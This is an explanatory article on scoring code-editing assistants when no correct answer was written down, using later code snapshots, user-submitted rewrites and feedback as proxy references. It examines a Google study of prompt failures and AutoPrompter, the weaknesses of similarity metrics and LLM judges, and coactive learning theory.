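# Judging model outputs by what users did next: later edits and feedback as stand-ins for a correct answer

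## What counts as the right answer when none was written down

People who build or choose large language models usually test them on problems whose answers they already have. In real use, a programmer asks for a change to her own code, or a doctor asks for a draft reply to a patient, and nobody has written down the correct output. Evaluators then infer it from what happened next. They treat the code as it stood half an hour later, or a correction that the user sent in, as the missing answer. This reconstruction is a proxy reference, which stands in for the wanted answer, meaning the output that would have satisfied the request.

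In an invented example, a developer has a fifteen-line function that collects the email addresses of active customers from a list and logs a warning whenever an active customer has no address. She selects the function in her editor and types "simplify this". The assistant offers a four-line version that still collects the addresses but drops the warning. She accepts it, notices that the warning is gone and puts it back, which brings the function to seven lines. Thirty minutes after her request, the function has nine lines, because a colleague has asked for an option to include inactive customers.

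Any of the three versions could be taken as the right answer, but each has a problem. She accepted the four lines, then had to repair them. The seven lines do what the old function did, but she reached them by patching a draft she didn't write. She kept the nine lines, but they include a feature that wasn't part of her request to "simplify this". An evaluator who treats the nine lines as correct will mark down a model that returns the seven lines straight away, even though that model would have saved her the repair.

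### How outputs normally get a score

A reference answer is an output that someone has fixed as correct before the test begins. The evaluator compares the model's output with it, either by exact match or with a formula such as BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. For well-known coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, people wrote the task descriptions, solutions and tests by hand. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) looked for a way to avoid this manual work. They had a model describe existing code in words and rebuild the code from that description, then checked whether the result behaved like the original. On HumanEval problems, these scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the standard ones across seven models. But the method needs existing code as its reference, so it cannot determine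 what a user wanted from code that had not been written yet.

Unit tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, applies them. Each problem pairs an issue, which is a bug report or feature request from a public software project, with the change that resolved it. The model is given the issue and the code as it was before that change. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Others pass both before and after, and are there to check that the model's change doesn't break anything else. The output counts as correct only if it passes all the tests.

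Even here the written answer can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a specific function name that did not appear in the issue, so correct fixes failed. Because the audit covered only troublesome problems, this share should not be applied to the whole benchmark. *TestJack* (2026) reports a similar weakness in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, where the prompts for 29 of the 113 tasks left out at least one requirement that most otherwise successful models then skipped. On such tasks, an output that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong.

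Expert grading replaces a fixed answer with a specialist's judgement. It works better for open-ended tasks, but OpenAI calls it resource-intensive. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an output or compares it with a reference. The judge prompt in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) supplies the surrounding code, the selected lines, the user's instruction and two candidate edits, and asks which edit is better. It includes no reference answer, so the judge relies on its own reading of the instruction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses model-generated labels, calibrated against human ones, for 39 of the 54 directories in its code-quality benchmark, and describes this as "the arrangement we spend the rest of the paper arguing against".

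### What real requests leave out

None of these methods works well for "simplify this". No reference answer exists. Unit tests could check that the function still returns the right addresses and writes its warnings, but the original fifteen-line function would pass them too. An expert or an LLM judge could judge which version is simpler but would have to guess whether the developer cared about the warning.

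Requests as vague as hers are common. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 of developers' opening requests to coding agents with 1,229 benchmark problems. Of the real requests, 88% gave only the problem, or the problem and a little extra information such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Only 5% of the real requests included the behaviour the user wanted from a bug fix or the reason for a new feature. These details would narrow down the right answer, and adding the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 percentage points.

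Evaluators can try to reconstruct the missing answer from what the user was doing. For *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 2,672 edits that 458 users of an editor extension had accepted. They kept two programming languages and removed near-duplicates and trivial or stylistic requests, which left about 470 problems, and they managed to build tests for 109 of these. Experienced programmers inferred what each user had meant from the instruction, the highlighted code and the cursor position, and discarded requests that stayed ambiguous. The benchmark is careful, but it covers the requests whose answers are easiest to determine and would probably exclude one like "simplify this".

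In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, a post about the coding tool Cursor, Jain says the right answer is hard to define because most requests have many valid approaches. A benchmark can pick one approach and penalise the others, or it can add requirements that the user never stated, but Jain thinks neither gives an accurate measure of performance. Cursor's own benchmark instead pairs each request with the code that a developer later committed (saved to the project's permanent history) and treats that code as the solution.

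### One request, one observed future

Let *x* be the request and its context, here the two typed words, the selected lines and the rest of the file. Let *y* be the output the assistant showed, here the four lines, and let *y\** be the answer the user wanted. If several outputs would have satisfied the request, *y\** is any one of them. Let *S_t(y)* be the state of the code at time *t* if the user sees *y*. With *t* in minutes, *S_30(y)* is the nine-line function. A snapshot is a saved copy of *S_t(y)*.

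Now suppose that a new model answers the same request with *y′*. The evaluator would like to know how close *y′* comes to *y\**, and measures how close it comes to *S_t(y)* instead:

- score wanted: sim(*y′*, *y\**)
- score computed: sim(*y′*, *S_t(y)*)

Here sim is any measure of similarity, from character matching to an LLM judge's verdict. If *S_t(y)* equals *y\**, the two scores agree. But *S_t(y)* depends on *y*. If the assistant had offered a tidier loop with the warning intact, the developer might have accepted it. The code at minute 30 would then have been different, and the logs don't contain that version.

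Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A unit, such as a patient or a classroom, has one potential response for each treatment it might receive, but an observer sees only the response to the treatment it did receive. Here the unit is one request at one moment, the treatments are the outputs the assistant might have shown, and the response is the later state of the code. Whether the new model's output would have served the developer better is therefore a counterfactual question, because it depends on what she would have done with an edit she never saw.

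Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that are usually untestable. One is to assume that a unit stays the same between trials. This is reasonable for a light switch that is flicked off and on, but harder to assume for the developer, who has seen the four lines after the first trial. The other is to give different treatments to different units and compare averages. With random assignment, this can show which of two assistants leaves people with better code overall, but not what would have happened after this one request under the other treatment.

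Ordinary usage logs lack even random assignment. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page classes these sessions as observational field data because only one system answered each prompt.

### Three meanings of "what the user wanted"

People mean at least three different things by *y\**, although so far it has looked like a single hidden answer. We can use the example to distinguish them.

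When the developer typed the request, she had in mind the same function with less nesting and the warning still included. The wanted answer *y\** is defined by this intention. An output satisfies the request if it does what she meant, including in ways she had not thought of.

Without the assistant, she would have untangled two nested conditions, stopped at eleven lines and thought that good enough. This unaided version is written *S_t(∅)*, the state of the code if the assistant shows nothing. It may differ from what she hoped for, since people often ask for help because they expect something better than their own attempt. She might also have left the code alone, in which case the unaided version is the original fifteen lines.

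The answer she would endorse on reflection may differ from both. Suppose another file in the project already contains a well-tested function that does this job. If she had known about it, she would have deleted her own function and called that one in a single line. An assistant that proposed that line would have scored badly against the snapshot and against her unaided version. She might have rejected the suggestion at the time because she didn't know about the other file.

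*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. The instruction "simplify this" allows the model to drop the warning, but the user's intention does not. Revealed preferences are those shown by behaviour, and an evaluator who relies on later code has access to little else. The user's considered view is closest to what *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), summarising Gabriel, lists as informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they were rational and informed.

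The intention may also be half-formed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and they went back to revise earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Nine people are too few to show how common it is, but the same could happen to the developer, who may not realise she cares about the warning until it disappears. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the stronger view that people construct their preferences through interaction, so a system fitted to what they want at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If that is right, some requests have no complete *y\** when they are made, and an evaluator has to choose when to define it.

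### What users leave behind

Five kinds of evidence bear on the wanted answer.

| Evidence | In the example | What an evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The nine-line function at minute 30 | A complete proxy reference |
| User-submitted rewrite: a corrected output that the user deliberately writes and sends as feedback | The seven-line function, if she takes the trouble to send it | A complete proxy reference |
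| Retention: how much of the output is still present after a stated time or at a commit | Three of the four lines, or 75% | A score for the shown output |
| Rating | A thumbs-down, or a vote for a rival edit | A verdict on the shown output |
| Reply | "You removed the warning" | A verdict, sometimes with a reason |

The last column affects what an evaluator can do next. A snapshot or a rewrite is itself an answer, so an evaluator can compare a new model's output with it. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) did this with both at Google. Retention, ratings and replies concern only the output the user saw, so a thumbs-down on the four lines doesn't provide a score for a fifth candidate.

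Editing, deleting, asking again and moving on are all implicit feedback, which is behaviour that an evaluator uses to infer how satisfied the user is without asking her. Snapshots and retention record such behaviour. Most replies are also implicit feedback, because the developer writes her next message to get the work done, and someone has to decide whether it is a complaint. Baumann and colleagues use an LLM judge to sort messages into categories such as corrections, rejections and failure reports, and they checked its labels against human ones. Ratings and rewrites are explicit feedback, because the user knows that she is giving it.

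Studies define the right answer differently, and the definition affects the score. Baumann and colleagues compute retention both as a share of everything the agent wrote and as a share that excludes code the agent itself overwrote before the commit. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) follows an accepted piece of code through a series of snapshots, which an editor extension saved whenever the developer paused for a second. Liang and colleagues had no tests for these files. They treat a model's success at predicting the final snapshot as agreement with the edits they observed, not as proof that the model understood what the developer intended.

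### Five ways later code can miss the wanted answer

That caution has good grounds, since *S_t(y)* can differ from *y\** for at least five reasons.

The snapshot may capture unfinished work, such as a function that does not run because the developer is halfway through restoring the warning. Waiting longer makes this less likely, but the snapshot may then include unrelated work, such as the colleague's option for inactive customers. No choice of *t* removes both errors, because tasks differ in length and people switch between them without notice.

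She may also have changed her mind. After seeing the four-line function, she might decide that it should return each address only once, and rewrite it. The later code then reflects what she wants now, so it is a poor record of what she asked for. Baumann and colleagues use the term "mind changers" for users who do this on a larger scale, redirecting the goal partway through a session.

She may also settle for less. The warning is gone and she has a deadline, so she leaves the four lines as they are, although she knows they fall short of what she wanted. Retention is 100% and the snapshot matches the output exactly. If she instead gave up and restored the old function, the log would look different, but it would still be a mistake to treat the final code as what she wanted.

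Anchoring, the influence of a draft on what the person shown it finally writes or accepts, is harder to see because the user may not notice it. Suppose she restores the warning but keeps the compressed style of the assistant's draft, which she would not have chosen or asked for. She is content with the result, but she would have been just as content with different code if the assistant had shown her a different draft.

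These errors affect comparisons between models differently. Unfinished and unrelated work mostly add differences that no model could have predicted from the request, which lowers every model's score and makes the models harder to rank. Settling and anchoring pull *S_t(y)* towards *y*, which favours the model that wrote the original output and any that write like it. A larger log does not remove this advantage. A user's change of mind can have either effect, depending on whether the output prompted it. Correcting for any of these errors requires an assumption about how people edit, which formal models of edits are meant to supply.

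## The Google study that took reference answers from later code

Nam and colleagues studied why an AI editing tool at Google sometimes failed the developers who used it. As stand-ins for the correct answer, they used snapshots of the code taken 30 minutes later and a smaller number of rewrites submitted by users. They then asked what the developer would have had to type to get each of these results from the tool.

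The tool, Transform Code, is part of the code editor that Google's engineers use. A developer selects code and types an instruction, and the tool shows an edit that she can accept or reject. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions average 37 characters, and its examples include "add tests" and "fix".

### Repeated prompts as a sign of dissatisfaction

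To find requests that had gone wrong, the researchers first searched one month of logs for developers who sent exactly the same words again within 10 minutes, for code within three lines of the first selection. The researchers treated the repeat as a sign that the first edit had failed, because someone who likes an edit has little reason to ask for it again.

The researchers had about 108,000 pairs of prompts that developers sent within 10 minutes of each other for similar code, and about 22,000 pairs (20%) were identical. The other pairs are harder to interpret, since "rename this" followed by "add null check" is probably two separate tasks. They read about 130 pairs from the same region of code and judged that around half concerned different tasks. When developers reworded a prompt for the same task, they usually changed only a few characters.

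Treating identical repeated prompts as a sign of failure can flag good edits and miss bad ones. A developer might want the same small change on two neighbouring lines and be happy with both results. The missed failures are probably the larger problem. Nam and colleagues found that after a poor edit, developers typically fixed the code by hand or adjusted the prompt slightly, and neither leaves an identical prompt in the log. The data would therefore leave out the developer who asked for "simplify this", accepted four lines and put the warning back herself.

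The sample therefore consists of people who cared enough to try again but did not rephrase. They may write sparser prompts than people who rephrase, which would make missing information look like a more common cause of failure than it is.

### From half-hour snapshots to 107 references

For these requests, Nam and colleagues took a snapshot of the code at 30 minutes. They assumed the developer would eventually finish the task, however bad the tool's edit had been. The half hour was a guess at how long developers keep editing, including on tasks that require looking something up. The researchers expected some snapshots to be wrong, because a developer might give up on the task or do other work in the meantime.

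Five automatic rules removed the least promising cases before anyone read them.

| Discard the case if | What the rule is meant to remove | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The later code is identical to the code before the request | Edits that the developer decided not to make | Tasks she dropped because the tool failed, and tasks that took more than 30 minutes |
| The later code is identical to the tool's edit | Edits that satisfied her | Poor edits that she settled for |
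| The later change or the tool's edit runs to more than 10,000 characters | Cases too long to check by hand | Large tasks, and small tasks followed by a lot of other work |
| No snapshot exists at 30 minutes | Files that she deleted | Short-lived scripts on which the tool may have done well or badly |
| The later change only deletes code | Code that she simply took out | Genuine requests to remove something |

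The second rule has the largest effect on what we can learn from the data. It keeps only cases where the later code differs from the tool's edit, so every remaining case looks like a failure, even if the edit was good and the developer then built on it. Suppose the assistant had returned the seven-line function with its warning intact, and the developer had then added her colleague's option for inactive customers. The rule would keep this case, and only a human reader could tell that the edit had been fine.

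The rule against pure deletions also excludes some requests like hers. Some code can be simplified just by taking out redundant lines, but a request to simplify stays in the data only if the developer also wrote something new.

These rules left 496 cases. Two of the researchers read them and removed the 389 (78%) in which the later code contained changes unrelated to the prompt, leaving 107. This suggests that raw half-hour snapshots are often unsuitable as reference answers for scoring models. The share removed could be lower elsewhere, since these cases came from one tool and from requests that developers had repeated, but it would have to be much lower before manual checking became unnecessary.

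Reviewing the cases introduces its own selection bias. To decide whether a change is unrelated, a reviewer has to interpret the prompt. If the developer wanted something unusual that her short prompt didn't convey, her later code may look like a different task, and the reviewer may remove the case. The remaining references therefore probably fit the obvious reading of their prompts better than the answers developers wanted would. The review also does little to catch settling, where a developer puts up with the tool's code, or anchoring, where she copies the style of its draft, because the resulting code still looks related to the request.

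### Rewrites that developers sent in

User-submitted rewrites needed less guesswork. The tool stored each one with the prompt, the surrounding code and the tool's failed edit. Nam and colleagues thought the rewrites most probably matched what developers intended, because developers had made them on purpose.

There were few rewrites to use as reference answers. Google had already used some to train the model behind the tool, so testing on those would have given it answers it had already seen. Excluding them left 52. Rewriting takes effort, and most users don't even leave a rating. In a study of conversational coding assistants, *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) could infer satisfaction from users' wording in about 8% of interactions. That was more than 13 times the rate of explicit feedback, which implies that users gave explicit feedback in less than about 0.6% of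 interactions.

Rewrites also need checking. Tabachnyk and colleagues collected theirs from volunteers and had to remove some by hand, because the engineer had recorded unrelated edits or the stored context didn't explain the change. If the cleanest rewrites went into the training set, the remaining 52 may be somewhat worse than rewrites in general.

There is good evidence that curated rewrites contain information about what users want. In a randomised comparison at Google, users accepted 63% of edits from a model trained on 400 of these rewrites, against 55% from the same model without that training. The users judged new edits for themselves, so the gain does not depend on treating any rewrite as correct. However, acceptance is only a first reaction, and the experiment provides no evidence about snapshots.

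Together the two sources gave 159 examples, about two thirds of them from snapshots. Nam and colleagues set aside 111 for analyzing what had gone wrong and 48 for testing. They then dropped requests that were only for documentation or a simple renaming, leaving 72 for analysis and 33 for testing.

The researchers left these cases out because they are partly a matter of taste. One developer asked for a description of a setting called "frontCamera". The tool wrote a comment of several lines, and the developer's own version was a single line. Both are reasonable descriptions, and an outsider can't tell why the longer one was unsatisfactory. Excluding such cases makes the remaining references easier to grade, but it removes a third of the examples, and the results no longer cover requests where the user cares mostly about style.

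### Which prompt would have produced the later code?

With a reference for each failed request, the researchers could investigate what the developer should have typed. They gave Google's Gemini model the original prompt, the surrounding code, the failed edit and the reference, and asked it to explain what the prompt had left out and write a better one. They then sent the better prompt to Transform Code and checked whether the tool produced the reference.

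It did so in 43 of the 72 cases, or 60%. Nam and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, and it is useful as one because it shows that in many cases the tool could have made the edit given only a different instruction. It is weaker evidence of what the developer had in mind, because Gemini had already seen the answer and could put parts of it into the prompt.

One case closely resembles the invented "simplify this" example. A developer typed "make it simpler", and the tool removed an assignment that looked redundant. Her later code kept the original conditions and used a "continue" statement, which skips to the next round of a loop. The improved prompt specified the original behaviour, the "continue" statement and the condition under which it should run. With that prompt the tool made the correct edit, but a developer who could write it had already worked out most of the edit.

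The other 29 cases failed for several reasons. Some edits, such as adding dozens of imports with no clear pattern, could not be described briefly. In other cases, the model could not make the edit even with a good prompt. In some, Transform Code produced an edit that the researchers considered better than the "desired" one. They thought the developer might have accepted it if she had seen it, but they counted it as a mismatch because they did not know what she had intended.

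That decision follows from the method, because an edit that improves on the later code still differs from it. The researchers do not say how many such edits there were, so it is unclear how much these edits lower the 60% figure.

### Five kinds of missing information

The study sorted the 72 failures by what the prompts had left out. Three researchers developed the categories on 18 cases, and two then labelled the other 54 separately. Their agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). A prompt could receive up to two labels.

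| Missing from the prompt | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector" did not give the type of the vector |
| How to make the change | 28 | "replace with read -r-p" did not explain how to assign the user's input to a variable |
| What the developer was trying to achieve | 12 | "make it simpler" did not say which behaviour to keep |
| Background about the rest of the code | 11 | A request to add a library did not say where the library was |
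| Where the change applied | 6 | "surround values with #" did not say that it meant every call in the selection |

Five prompts did not seem to be missing anything, so a failed edit need not mean the prompt was bad. An LLM built its own list of seven categories, which the researchers found largely similar to theirs.

The two most frequent categories are also the most likely to be affected by hindsight. "Missing" means absent from the prompt but present in the later code. A developer who ends up with a particular type of vector may have known from the start that she needed it, or she may have chosen it only after another type didn't work, in which case she could not have put it in her prompt. The labels therefore cover both information the developer had but didn't share and information she learned only later.

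### What the 27% measures

Nam and colleagues then built AutoPrompter, which tries to fill these gaps before anyone knows the answer. It receives the original prompt, the failed edit and the surrounding code, but no reference. Using the five categories as a checklist, it writes several improved prompts of under 50 words each, or asks for more information if it cannot work out what is missing. Transform Code turns the prompts into edits, and one of three strategies picks the winner:

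- self-selection: AutoPrompter chooses the prompt it considers best
- farthest: the edit that differs most from the failed one wins
- LLM: a language model reads the candidate edits and chooses one

The reason for "farthest" is that if the developer disliked the first edit, the one she wanted is more likely to be some distance from it.

Two of the researchers judged whether each chosen edit did the same thing as the reference. With "farthest", 9 of the 33 test cases were correct, or 27%. This is the share of previously failed requests that AutoPrompter repaired. The paper's abstract calls it "a 27% improvement in edit correctness", which a reader could easily take to mean that the tool became 27% better overall. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*, a later version of the study for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the same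 figure and the same number of categories in its abstract. The later abstract says that frequent re-prompting "signals significant developer struggle", while the earlier one said only that it "can be an indicator" of struggle.

With 33 cases, the true repair rate could be well above or below 27%. The lower limit of an exact 95% confidence interval, also known as a Clopper-Pearson interval, is the repair rate at which nine or more successes would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. The upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer would have that chance.

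- lower end: P(X ≥ 9 | n = 33, *p*) = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.133
- upper end: P(X ≤ 9 | n = 33, *p*) = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.455

The result is therefore compatible with a repair rate of about 13% to 46% on failures like these. This interval accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the test. It does not account for wrong reference answers, or for 27% being the best result among three strategies compared on the same 33 cases. Self-selection scored 17%.

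To estimate how much was achievable, the researchers also ran AutoPrompter with the reference in view, and it succeeded in about 37% of cases. The 27% achieved without the reference looks strong by comparison, at roughly three quarters of that figure, but 37% is better read as another estimate from a small sample than as a ceiling. A similar exercise with the answer in view had reproduced 60% of the 72 analysis cases, though it used different instructions, and the test cases may have been harder.

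The results also don't include a second attempt with the unchanged prompt, which would have been an easy comparison to run. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so if researchers select requests on which a model failed once and try again, some will succeed by chance. The developers who repeated their prompts word for word may have been hoping for this. Part of the 27% could therefore come from having several more tries.

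The test also could not have revealed any harm. All 33 requests had already failed, so the score could only rise or stay at zero. In everyday use, AutoPrompter would also rewrite prompts that were working. Tabachnyk and colleagues report a 68% acceptance rate for Transform Code. If we assume for illustration that accepted edits are good and the others are bad, 320 of every 1,000 requests would fail, and AutoPrompter would repair about 87 of them. Users would be worse off if it spoiled more than 13% of the 680 good edits.

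Nobody has measured that rate for AutoPrompter, but it is unlikely to be zero. Yang, Shi and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models filled in unstated requirements correctly by default in 41.1% of cases. They also found that spelling out every requirement did not consistently help, because models follow long instructions imperfectly and requirements can conflict. A wrong guess by AutoPrompter would be even worse, because it would turn an open request into a precise request for something else.

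A simple way to limit this danger is to run AutoPrompter only after a developer has repeated her prompt. The 33 cases would then be much closer to the right test population. The researchers present the result as a demonstration that missing details can often be inferred from the code, and nine successes are enough for that modest purpose.

### Scoring an edit against a proxy reference

Nam and colleagues also scored every edit automatically in three ways. Comparing these scores with the human verdicts on the same edits shows how far automatic scoring can be trusted, even if the reference is assumed to be correct.

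ChrF compares short runs of characters. It counts how many runs of one to six characters the edit and the reference have in common. Precision is the share of the edit's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the edit. After averaging each over the six lengths, the version used here combines them as

ChrF = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

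An identical text scores 1, and a text with no characters in common scores 0.

Gestalt pattern matching instead finds the longest stretch of characters that both texts contain, then repeats the search separately on the text to its left and the text to its right until nothing more matches. If *M* is the total number of matched characters, the score is 2*M* divided by the combined length of the two texts.

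Neither method has any notion of what the code does. Take a request to collect the email addresses of active customers:

```python
# reference
return [c.email for c in customers if c.active]

# edit A
return [c.email for c in customers if not c.active]

# edit B
return [person.email for person in customers if person.active]
```

Gestalt and ChrF both score edit A well above edit B, although edit A returns the addresses of exactly the wrong customers and edit B does the same as the reference with a longer variable name. Edit A has 51 characters, which include all 47 characters of the reference in order, so its Gestalt score is 94/98, or 0.96. Edit B has 62 characters, of which 44 match, so its score is 88/109, or 0.81. With spaces ignored, ChrF gives edit A 0.90 and edit B 0.60.

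The problem goes beyond variable names. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) gives a Java example in which the reference finds the position of an item in a list. One candidate only checks whether the item is in the list, while another finds its position with a differently written loop. BLEU, which compares word sequences, scores the first candidate higher, although only the second does the same job as the reference.

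The same thing happened on a larger scale in the AutoPrompter test. For the judge score, an LLM rated how similar in meaning each edit was to the reference.

| Edits from | ChrF | Gestalt | LLM judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.545 | 0 |
| AutoPrompter, self-selection | 0.621 | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.167 |
| AutoPrompter, farthest | 0.656 | 0.634 | 0.673 | 0.272 |
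| AutoPrompter, LLM | 0.699 | 0.661 | 0.638 | 0.259 |
| AutoPrompter with the reference in view | 0.771 | 0.720 | 0.719 | 0.367 |

The original edits all failed, yet they have a ChrF of 0.652. Each edit and its reference started from the same code, so they share much of their text whether or not the edit is right. A ChrF of 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that an edit is two thirds correct.

From the original prompt to "farthest", ChrF rises by only 0.004 while the human score rises from 0% to 27%. The average ChrF can barely change despite these repairs if other edits get worse. Suppose the nine repaired edits started at the average of 0.652 and ended up identical to the reference. The other 24 would then have lost 0.125 on average. That would not be surprising, because the strategy is designed to choose edits unlike the first one, which shared most of its text with the reference.

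Self-selection is a worse case, because the human graders credited it with about one repair in six, yet all three automatic scores ranked it below the edits that had failed every time. A team that relied on any of those scores would have concluded that this version of AutoPrompter made the edits worse. The automatic scores also differ on the best strategy. The one that uses an LLM came first on both text measures, but the judge's top score went to "farthest". The human scores, 0.272 and 0.259, are too close to settle this, since they differ by less than half a case.

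Some of the contrast between the human scores and the others comes from the scoring method. The researchers set the human score for the original edits to zero because they had selected those edits as failures, rather than having graders judge them afresh. The human score is also pass or fail, while the others give partial credit, so an edit can move closer to the reference without raising its human score. Still, the researchers base their conclusions on the human scores, and note that text similarity often fails to track human judgement when differences are small.

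Larger comparisons support them. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) had software developers grade generated code and compared the grades with six automatic measures. ChrF was one of the two measures closest to the human grades, but on short Python answers no measure could reliably identify the better of two models when their scores were less than five points apart on a scale of 0 to 100. On longer and more uniform code, the margin was two points. The gain from "farthest" is 0.4 points, which would fall short of both margins, and the LLM strategy's gain of 4.7 points would fall short of the five-point margin. A similarity score can separate a very good model from a very bad one, but most choices are between models that are closer in quality.

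### How far an LLM judge can replace the human graders

A judge that understands code should catch the missing "not" in the earlier example, and many evaluators hope it can replace the two researchers. The evidence is mixed, partly because judges are given quite different tasks.

The most encouraging result comes from *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which predicts a user's next request to an AI editor. Its judge decides whether the predicted request would lead to the same edit as the real one. A human annotator who could not see the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 93 of 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86, as high as between the two human graders in the AutoPrompter test. Like a judge with a proxy reference, this judge had something real to compare each prediction with.

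Judges do worse without a reference. *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) asked a judge whether changes to the structure of code were correct. The judge agreed with human evaluators 77.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.047. Most of the changes were correct, and a judge that approves nearly everything will often be right in such a sample. It agreed with the humans far less often about the incorrect changes, which are the ones an evaluator needs it to catch.

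Judges can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs, each in a correct and a faulty version. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that judges approximate human preferences on average but are sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the instructions. A team can learn whether its judge approves or rejects too much only by checking it against people on the team's own cases, including a fair number of bad edits.

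When Transform Code's edit is better than the developer's, a judge that compares it with the later code will mark it down, however capable the judge is. The human graders had the same difficulty, since they too were asked whether the edit was equivalent to the reference.

Nam and colleagues suggest a way to use later code without similarity scores. AutoPrompter could write a better prompt for each failed request in old logs, and Transform Code could produce a new edit from that prompt. If the edit were identical to a later snapshot, it would go into the training data as a correct answer. The new edit comes only from the original request and its context, so an exact match makes it unlikely that the snapshot contains unrelated work, and nobody has to read the case to check. However, this method would select only edits that the current tool can already produce character for character. It would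 exclude a case where the developer wrote `person` and the tool wrote `c`.

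## What an edit can reveal in principle

Anyone who uses later code as a reference answer assumes something about why people edit. The most modest assumption is that an edit makes the output better. When the developer put the warning back into her function, she showed that she preferred the seven lines to the four, though she might have liked some third version more. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) builds a theory of learning on this assumption. In coactive learning, a system shows an output, the user responds with something a little better, and the system adjusts. In one of the paper's examples, a service recommends film A to a viewer, who then browses and rents film B. She prefers B to A, but she may have missed a film she would have liked even more.

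### An edit as an improvement

Let *U(x, y)* be the value of output *y* to a user who made request *x*. Let *y\** be the output with the highest value, and *ȳ* the version she ends up with after editing. Nobody observes *U*. Shivaswamy and Joachims call her feedback strictly α-informative if

*U(x, ȳ)* − *U(x, y)* ≥ α [*U(x, y\*)* − *U(x, y)*]

Under this condition, the edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between what she saw and the best output. If she values the four lines she saw at 0.2, her seven-line edit at 0.4 and the best possible function at 0.6, she has closed half the gap, so the condition holds for any α up to 0.5. An evaluator who treats the edited version as the correct answer in effect assumes that α is 1.

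Some edits make the output worse, so a looser condition subtracts a slack term, ξ, from the right-hand side to measure how far an edit falls short of the required improvement. With α at 0.5, the developer's edit should add at least 0.2. If she introduces a bug and lowers the value by 0.1 instead, the slack is 0.3.

Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, scores each possible output as a weighted sum of its features and shows the one with the highest score. After each edit, it adds the features of the edited version to the weights and subtracts those of the version it showed. Regret is the average value the user loses per request because she did not see the best output. After *T* requests, it satisfies

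*REG_T* ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (α*T*) + 2*R*‖*w\**‖ / (α√*T*)

The bound assumes that the user's value is a weighted sum of these features, and that her weights *w\** stay the same across requests. ‖*w\**‖ is the size of the weights, and *R* is an upper limit on the size of the features.

If *R* and ‖*w\**‖ are 1, α is 0.5, and one edit in ten has a slack of 0.3 while the others have none, the average slack is 0.03. After 10,000 requests the bound is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, and after a million it is 0.06 + 0.004 = 0.064. Edits that make only small improvements slow the learning down, but enough of them can still lead to the best outputs. Bad edits are a more lasting problem, because their part of the bound doesn't shrink as the data grow.

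Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the basic assumption on records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. For each question, they took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked to the top. They then compared the rearranged list with the original, using grades that five assessors had given the results. The rearranged list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, and in most of the others the clicks had not changed the order. This held even for students who had received Google's top ten results in reverse order. The study is small, and clicking is much easier than editing, but it shows that ordinary behaviour can indicate a better result far more often than a worse one.

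The guarantee covers a system that learns from edits to its own outputs. It is much less useful to an evaluator scoring a new model on old edits, because the users who made those edits never saw the new model's outputs.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models, for which nobody can list the features that users value. Its bound keeps the slack term but replaces the second term with the accumulated error of whatever method learns to tell edited outputs from unedited ones. The guarantee is therefore only as good as that method, and Tucker and colleagues do not expect a simple formula for its error in a large neural network.

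The experiments tested this idea with simulated edits because human ones would have cost too much. A second model, trained as an expert, either supplied a better response or rewrote the end of the first model's response. Rewriting only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a summary was enough for the first model to improve. It also kept improving when more than 35% of the supposed improvements were worse than the original responses for summaries, and more than 45% for a general assistant.

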